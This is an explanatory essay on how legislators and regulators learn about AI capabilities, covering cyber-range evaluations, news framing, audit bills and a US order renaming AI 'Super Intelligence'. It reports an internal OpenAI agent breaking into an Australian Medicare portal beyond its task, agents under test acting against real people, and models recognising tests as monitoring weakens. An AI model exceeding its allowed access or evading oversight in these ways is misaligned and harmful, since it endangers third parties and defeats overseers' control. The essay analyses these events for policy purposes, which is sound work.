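One of the bills she worked on, the Consumers LEARN AI Act, would pay for a national campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do. Kelly and the Republican senator Mike Rounds introduced it in July 2024, and it had not become law when she gave her talk in February 2026. She advised scientists who want to influence Congress to write a one-page brief and, ideally, deliver it in person, which is close to what Zelizer did in his experiment.

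Wagstaff's account comes from one adviser in one office, and she liked the work. It is good evidence that some senators want technical help, but it doesn't show whether the help made their beliefs more accurate. Technical staff may also bring a slant. Some interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies pay for technical posts in government, and a former staff member thought that offices with more expertise were sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. The experts in those offices may have corrected a mistake, or they may have shared the industry's outlook.

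### What reaches legislators from the public

Critics of hype assume that a misinformed public passes its errors on to politicians. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in about five million public Twitter messages on AI and the messages members of Congress posted between 2017 and early 2021. He used statistical models to check whether members tended to change what they discussed after the public did.

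Members of Congress followed the public on Twitter in how much attention they paid to AI, but the way the public framed the subject had much less influence. They seemed to follow public framing only when people discussed AI's economic side, not when people discussed ethics. Public excitement or alarm may therefore lead politicians to pay attention to AI without determining what they think about it. The evidence is limited because Twitter users are not typical citizens, and because both groups may have been reacting to the same news, with politicians a few days slower.

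Legislators can also learn from polls what their voters want. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson polled 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending plans and gave half of the state's legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. This is normally good for democracy, but if voters are mistaken about a technology, legislators could pick up the mistake from an accurate poll faster than from newspapers.

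### Beliefs that nobody has checked

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have asked legislators or regulators what AI systems can do and compared their answers with test results. Hatz and colleagues come closest, but they asked officials how well informed they felt, which may not match how accurate their beliefs are. Government offices now test some models themselves, but those tests don't measure what the politicians who receive the results believe.

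Without such a study, nobody can say whether legislators overrate or underrate AI, or whether meeting a company's lobbyist leaves them better or worse informed. It would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask legislators on what share of Remote Labor Index projects the best agent matches a professional, give each of them a company's briefing, a staff member's briefing or a newspaper story, and then ask again. Comparing both sets of answers with the current score would show which sources made legislators' estimates more accurate and which made them less accurate.

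It can be hard to get legislators to respond. Only about 2% replied to the Schiffs' online survey. But all 76 legislators whom Zelizer approached agreed to meet an intern who had useful information about a bill, and 74 kept the appointment.

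## How regulators check claims for themselves

Officials who doubt what witnesses, lobbyists or newspapers tell them about an AI system can test the system. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry, does this. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a new name now that the White House wants agencies to say "Super Intelligence". When a company gives either body access to a model, that body's staff run structured tests of what the model can do, called capability evaluations, and report to the government.

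Testing AI systems directly lets officials bypass public descriptions, so human-like or exaggerated wording has much less chance to mislead them. But testers also have to describe their results in words, which could mislead in the same way, and they can report only on what companies let them see.

### From test to headline

In the simplest hacking evaluations, testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system and check whether the model can retrieve it. A cyber range is a harder test, in which an AI agent has to work its way through a simulated company network to reach a target.

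In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a British cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

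The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop people using the models for cyberattacks. It warned that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%. The model can therefore very probably break into this network more than three times in four under these conditions. These runs are much weaker evidence about other networks.

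The press covered the story the next day in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), and Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). Two days later, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained what the test did and did not establish.

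| Stage | Wording of the result | Conditions mentioned beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's report | "solved it in every completed run" | Safeguards disabled |
| Constantin's headline | "blew through" the test in five hours | None, though the summary mentions the safeguards |
| Shanklin's headline | "cracks" the test in five hours | None |
| Kovacs's headline | "Doesn't Survive Its First Round" | None |
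| Thesis9's opening | "Yes, in a test setting" | Safeguards off, no security team watching, a setup error that gave the model a head start |

The headlines used more dramatic verbs, but the institute's own title already described the models as acting. Leaving out the test conditions probably matters more. "Five hours" was the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, not a typical one. Someone who read only a headline could also conclude that anyone with a ChatGPT account can now break into a well-run company, which the test did not show.

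Learning about the missing condition about safeguards can also reassure people too much. Companies run models internally without the usual safeguards, and other developers release models that users can download and modify. The institute has found that the leading downloadable models match the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, systems as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available for anyone to modify by mid-2027.

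Officials did not have to rely on the headlines, because the National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the ranges. Constantin reports that the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice makes sense whether or not the public version of the model would refuse to help an attacker.

News coverage can also make a test result sound less worrying than it is. In April the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" over earlier ones and reported significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the danger of the "much-hyped" model was still uncertain, because the institute could not tell whether it could attack well-defended systems. This was a fair account of the uncertainty, but readers could easily remember it as a finding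 that the model cannot attack such systems.

Sceptics had another reason to doubt Anthropic, which had launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software from such models. According to Epoch AI, a research group, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the harm a model does depends on its abilities, who uses it and how well others defend themselves. Eight months after the April report, two newer models broke into a network with stronger defences.

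### What the prime minister heard

The AI Security Institute (2026) also sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Burnham spoke about AI to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published the letter that afternoon.

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The headline of Self (2026), in *Burnham*, used the prime minister's phrase "dangerous tipping point", by which he meant that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

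The institute described how good today's safety methods are, which testers can examine, while Burnham made a forecast. The institute's finding gives some reason to worry about a tipping point, but it is not evidence that one is close. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham concluded that humans must always retain control over AI systems. That follows from either claim, so the stronger wording probably made little difference to the policy here.

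### Where the route breaks

Regulators need access to a model before they can test it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give the British institute access to their new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so any refusal by OpenAI did not last. But a government that depends on a company's goodwill may get no results for the model that worries it most. The Zero Energy report covers only OpenAI's models, so anyone who reads it as a ranking will wrongly assume that other companies' models did worse. The institute expects to test those models later.

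Testers can also pause their own tests. In August the AI Security Institute reported that agents it was testing had taken action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened security, and resumed most of its work around the start of October. For several weeks, the government had less new evidence on hacking, one of the most dangerous AI abilities.

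American testers may not be fully independent. In November PBS News carried an Associated Press report (*AP sources*, 2026) that officials at the renamed American center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This need not change any result, and a president's staff have good reasons to want the findings early, but results that embarrass the White House or a company it favours could be delayed or softened.

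Testers also have little time before release. They must work between the day a company hands over a model and the day it wants to launch, and the company largely controls both dates. Tests also become less informative as models improve. The institute had expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin. Now that two models have passed every time, the range can show that a later model is at least this capable, but not how much more capable it is.

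Testing only finished models also leaves a gap, because agents can do harm while a company is still training or evaluating them. Daws reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear during training and evaluation. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

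Even a good result can lose its meaning when someone shortens it for a minister. "Low risk" leaves out who might be harmed, by whom, and with which safeguards running. An official could honestly describe the Zero Energy results as "low risk", thinking of the public version of the model, or as "a serious new threat", thinking of a stolen copy.

In the first week of December, the White House task force, OpenAI and Anthropic repeated the government's assessment that the companies' newly disclosed findings about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The same week, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, according to *The strongest AI bills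 yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Both phrases can be true, because replacing the cryptography in every bank and phone takes years, and it makes sense to start before anyone can break it. But a legislator who heard only the first might put the work off, and one who heard only the second might think bank accounts were already exposed. The first phrase also came partly from the companies that had made the discoveries.

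### An email to the wrong inbox

All these problems arise when somebody has tested a system, but in an Australian case officials didn't know there was anything to investigate. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, the same condition that made the Zero Energy results sound remote from everyday use.

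Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
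| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

About nine tenths of the delay, 83 days, came before OpenAI contacted the government. Services Australia had no description of the agent during that time, so no wording, human-like or plain, could have misled it. The flaw also stayed open to anyone else who found it.

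OpenAI's wording may have added a little to the delay afterwards. It wrote about a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and reported that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". A message beginning "our software broke into your server" might have reached the right people sooner, but it would still have waited for the daily check and could have saved a few days at most.

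The public learned of the breach in late September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement that the agent had reached non-public files. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) described officials' anger at the delay. In its email to the agency, OpenAI had said it found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

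Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government proposed a new regulator that could penalise companies for not allowing independent checks of their models or not "rapidly" reporting security incidents. A review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it developed. Like California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, that suggestion treats the model as doing the harm and the company as the offender.

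The government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", and that Australians should feel enormous confidence. Outsiders cannot check his summary against the report, much as the government had been unable to check what OpenAI told it.

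### Outages that looked like an attack

In November, officials and the public had to judge a string of failures before anyone knew the causes. Within about a week, problems hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. After a summer of news about runaway agents, many people immediately suspected AI. On 17 November, Fortune ran a headline describing the White House as "starting to admit" that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

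Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the failures seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

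"Zero indication" means that investigators had found nothing, which is weaker than knowing that there was nothing to find. How far it should change an official's mind depends on how likely investigators were to find traces if AI had been responsible. Suppose the official first thought there was a 20% chance of an AI attack, and that investigators would detect one within a week 60% of the time. These figures are invented. If the investigators find nothing, the chance becomes

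(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. That is a good reason to look for ordinary causes first, and no reason to stop investigating.

AI did play an indirect part. AI tools are finding security flaws faster, so companies are rushing to patch them before hackers can use them, and rushed patches can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. The more useful response to a bad patch is to test the next one properly before installing it, but someone who believed the "rogue AI" headline would want to hunt for an attacker.

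### Who would do the checking

Several proposals would give officials more information, but none of the American ones is law. The closest to taking effect is the White House's accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls "nonbinding". According to the Jerusalem Post, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is roughly what happened in Australia.

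*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sensibly keeps the White House's phrase in quotation marks, because the phrase doesn't specify what the auditors may see or whether they will run their own tests or only read the company's. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the announced terms don't require the auditors to send their findings to the government, so officials may learn only that an audit took place.

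Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing.

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Voluntary commitments |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
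| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Australian plan | The government's AI Safety Institute | Penalties for refusing checks or reporting incidents slowly |

The draft SAFE AI Act would do the most to change what officials know, because its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally as well as before release. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra at its public launch could not have revealed what an internal agent did in June. Government evaluators would also need the skill to notice problems. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where those people are in the Australian government's plan.

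Companies are trying to shape these rules too. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now.

The Medicare dates suggest that a duty to report incidents quickly would have removed most of the 29 days or more between when OpenAI recorded the breach and when it sent its email. It would not have shortened the weeks before that, because OpenAI found the breach only by going back over billions of past runs. Shortening that earlier delay requires the company, its auditor or a government evaluator to watch agents while they work.

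Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. In less than half that time, between April and December 2026, AI models went from first completing a cyber range that simulated a small, weakly defended company to breaking into the hardest range the British institute had built.

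## The US order to say "Super Intelligence"

Congress has not decided who should test AI systems, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order changing what the federal government calls them. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In most disputes about the language of AI, critics suspect journalists or companies of exaggerating, but in this case a government adopted the stronger term as policy.

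### What the order covers

The rule applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that isn't a statute. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley. Agencies have no deadline to switch. A government page that still uses "AI" therefore breaks no rule, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out.

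The oddest clause commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read literally, it might stop an official from answering a letter about AI, but officials do not seem to read it that way. On 13 November a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might have caused the failure that grounded flights across the country. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Mullin reminded the reporter that "we call it 'SI' around here" and then answered the question.

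The official reason for the change is accuracy. According to the order, "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The White House also said in a fact sheet that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

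The argument for the name is based on the most capable systems, but the order's definition also covers the least capable ones. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, which is any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. That includes spam filters and programs that suggest films.

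This definition is meant to be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact and to consider whether that definition should replace the legal definition of AI. It isn't clear whether he delivered a draft on time, since under the order he submits it to the president and not to the public. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition.

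### How the name came about

At the launch of his administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial" because the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". Hendrix writes that Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" that December while signing an order against state AI laws. On 19 September 2026, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme".

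Three days later, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now use "super" and that he hoped the world's would too. A State Department official instructed diplomats to change the term in all their documents, and Kratsios used it at the UN the next day. According to Stanciuc, Trump then held another Truth Social vote, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The voters were his own followers, and he had already announced his choice to the UN. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

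### Who has switched

Some agencies adopted the term at once. By the day after the order, NIST, the federal standards institute, had changed the title of a 2017 web page to *Super intelligence*. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* now presents the agency as a major funder of "SI research".

The White House was slower to adopt the term. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found that the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI", although one link on the White House's menu still read "AI.Gov".

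Giella found that agencies had mostly complied by December but often mixed the terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, introduces the programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. These mixtures suggest that staff changed titles and opening lines first, as people would if they were following an instruction rather than rethinking the subject.

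Companies don't have to follow the order. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, his rocket company's AI unit, to SpaceXSI. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, began calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and when he slipped and said "AI" at the White House he promised, "I am going to get good at this." But in Lawler (2026), *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, company representatives who would not speak on the record said they planned to use "SI" with the president and the federal government, and some didn't expect it to catch on elsewhere. An industry lobbyist quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, said the choice of term "isn't a fight you need to pick". So a chief executive's use of "SI" is good evidence that they want to get on with the White House, but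 not that they think the term is accurate.

Opponents have deliberately kept the old term. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology" in Washington. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence in the usual sense. Trump wrote in October that he would treat anyone who refused the new name as an "ENEMY".

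### More accurate or more alarming

The White House has a point about the old name, because "artificial" can mean fake, and people who hear it that way may underestimate what AI can do. Researchers have argued over the name since John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1969 that it might be easier to remove the phrase's misleading connotations than to stop using it.

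But there is little sign that Americans think AI is fake. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. People who thought AI was fake would be unlikely to worry about how fast it is developing. The order also keeps "intelligence", the word that critics such as Bender and Inie object to most.

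A second motive, according to Lawler, is that political and business leaders fear a public backlash against AI and data centres will slow the technology down, and hope a new name will have fewer negative associations. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, expects the opposite. He told Agence France-Presse that if "artificial" already encourages fear, then "'super' seems like something far more worrisome". He offered no evidence that "artificial" frightens people, so his view is an expert's guess about a brand, and the White House's hope is also a guess. On 4 December Trump himself used the word to express concern, saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

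Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, objects that "super intelligence" means going beyond human intelligence. AI developers have long used the single word "superintelligence" for a system that would outdo the best human minds in almost every field. Today's best systems are far ahead of any person at some tasks, but the best agent still falls short of a professional on most Remote Labor Index projects. By the developers' definition, the name overstates the overall ability of the strongest systems and is plainly false for a spam filter.

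### What a law is taken to cover

The order has not changed the scope of any law. A judge deciding whether a statute on artificial intelligence applies to a program will still use the definition that Congress wrote. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey therefore sees the immediate problem as managing two vocabularies. Federal agencies will write "SI" while state laws, contracts and companies' own policies keep using "AI". A firm that sells the same software to a federal agency and to the state of California will have to describe it in two ways.

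People who are not lawyers could easily misread the new term. Suppose a manager at a small company uses a simple program to rank job applications, and a federal agency publishes guidance on the safe use of Super Intelligence. Because the program makes recommendations, the guidance probably covers it. But the manager may assume the guidance is only for the largest AI companies and never open it. The term "AI" would have been less likely to mislead this manager, since companies have advertised such programs as AI for years.

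The order's definition could also make proposals to restrict AI seem broader than intended. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, by which he presumably meant systems more capable than people. Under the order's definition, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would cover film recommendations and spam filters. A competent drafter would rule out that reading in a bill, but an opponent could still use it in a speech, and the government's own definition would support the claim.

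The new statutory definition could have a larger effect than the name change has had. If Congress kept the broad definition and changed only the label, nothing would change except the wording of the laws. If it defined Super Intelligence narrowly, as the most capable systems, and replaced the legal definition of AI with that, laws that now cover simpler programs might no longer apply to them. If agencies still had to avoid the term "AI", they would also have no approved term for simpler programs such as spam filters.

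### Naming the systems that matter most

Officials who worry about catastrophe need a term for systems that might escape human control, and until September 2026 many of them used "superintelligence." In July 2026 the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026), which prepares research for that state's lawmakers, described "artificial superintelligence" as a theoretical form of intelligence beyond human capacity that nobody had yet developed. A lawmaker who read that memo in July and a federal web page using the term "Super Intelligence" in October could reasonably conclude that someone had developed it in the meantime.

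The confusion could also make warnings sound silly. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. The same autumn, the White House launched a competition for children to explore "super intelligence". A careful reader can tell the two terms apart by their spelling, but they sound the same in a hearing or a radio interview. A listener may conclude either that children are playing with something lethal or that Wang is afraid of software for schoolwork.

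This matters less because officials have some other words they can use. The order refers to "frontier systems", and the bills before Congress set out which advanced models they would regulate. British testers avoided the problem by naming the model and reporting which network it broke into and under what conditions. Specialists can therefore still be precise, but it is harder in headlines, speeches and summaries for busy ministers, where "superintelligence" used to stand in for a longer description. Mullin's correction during the flight stoppage shows how this could mislead people, since "an SI error" sounds much stranger than a software fault.

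### What the polls can and cannot show

The polls of autumn 2026 cannot be used to compare opinion before and after the order, even though it gave the new name a start date.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, late September | Which term is better for the technology | "Artificial intelligence" 53%, "super intelligence" 9% |
| Associated Press and NORC, published 8 October | Views on the speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast" |
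| Quinnipiac, reported 9 October | Voters' satisfaction with Trump's approach to AI | 25% satisfied, 58% dissatisfied |

The Quinnipiac result partly reflects opinions of Trump, and a voter could dislike his approach because it is too lax, because it is too enthusiastic, or because it is his. YouGov asked people which name they liked, not how the name affects them. Someone may prefer "artificial intelligence" because it is familiar, without finding "super intelligence" any more frightening.

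The 64% figure is the most relevant, but a single poll cannot show a change. Suppose, for illustration, that the same question had produced 60% in August and that each poll had surveyed 1,000 people. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of about four points between two such polls, so opinion might not have changed. Even if it had, the name would be only one of many possible causes. In late September, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into their Medicare portal, and the news spread beyond Australia. Trump signed the order at a summit where six technology companies also signed a safety accord, so the name and the risks were publicized together.

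Most people had also rarely heard the new name. When Trump used "SI" on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November, the interviewer kept saying "AI". If a fifth of the public had noticed the name and it made them five points more worried, the national figure would rise by one point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

### A test that would isolate the word

Pollsters have a standard way round these difficulties, the split-wording survey. They divide one sample at random, ask each part the same question on the same days, and change only the words they want to test. News events then affect every group equally. A version for this case might have four groups:

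| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Is artificial intelligence developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed?" |
| 2 | The same question with "super intelligence" |
| 3 | The question with "super intelligence", after a sentence giving the legal definition |
| 4 | The question with "super intelligence", after a sentence explaining that the president wants the government to use this name |

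The difference between groups 1 and 2 would measure the effect of the word. If group 2 were more worried than group 1 but group 3 were not, the word would probably have misled people about which systems the question covered, and a definition would be enough to correct this. If group 3 were also more worried, the cause would more likely be the sound of "super". Group 4 would show how much people were reacting to Trump. The pollsters would have to report its results by party, because opposite reactions could cancel out in the total.

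The sample would have to be large. With 1,000 people in each group and about 64% answering "too fast", the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042

or about four points. In the 2021 experiment on arguments about AI, a whole sentence about the end of humanity lowered support for developing AI by only three points, so one word may well do less. Cutting the margin to two points takes about 4,400 people in each group. Names had larger effects in experiments where people knew little else about a system, but most Americans now know something about AI.

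The same method could test whether the name changes which programs managers think the law covers. Researchers could send managers identical guidance under the two names and ask whether it applied to a program their company used, such as one that ranks job applications. Unlike opinions about the speed of AI, the managers' answers would be right or wrong.

It isn't clear whether any pollster has yet run a split-wording test with "super intelligence". The results of such a test will get harder to interpret with time. Trump has called people who refuse the term enemies, and California has ordered its agencies to refuse it, so more and more people will associate the term with a political party, and their answers will be weaker evidence of how "super" affects their beliefs about AI.
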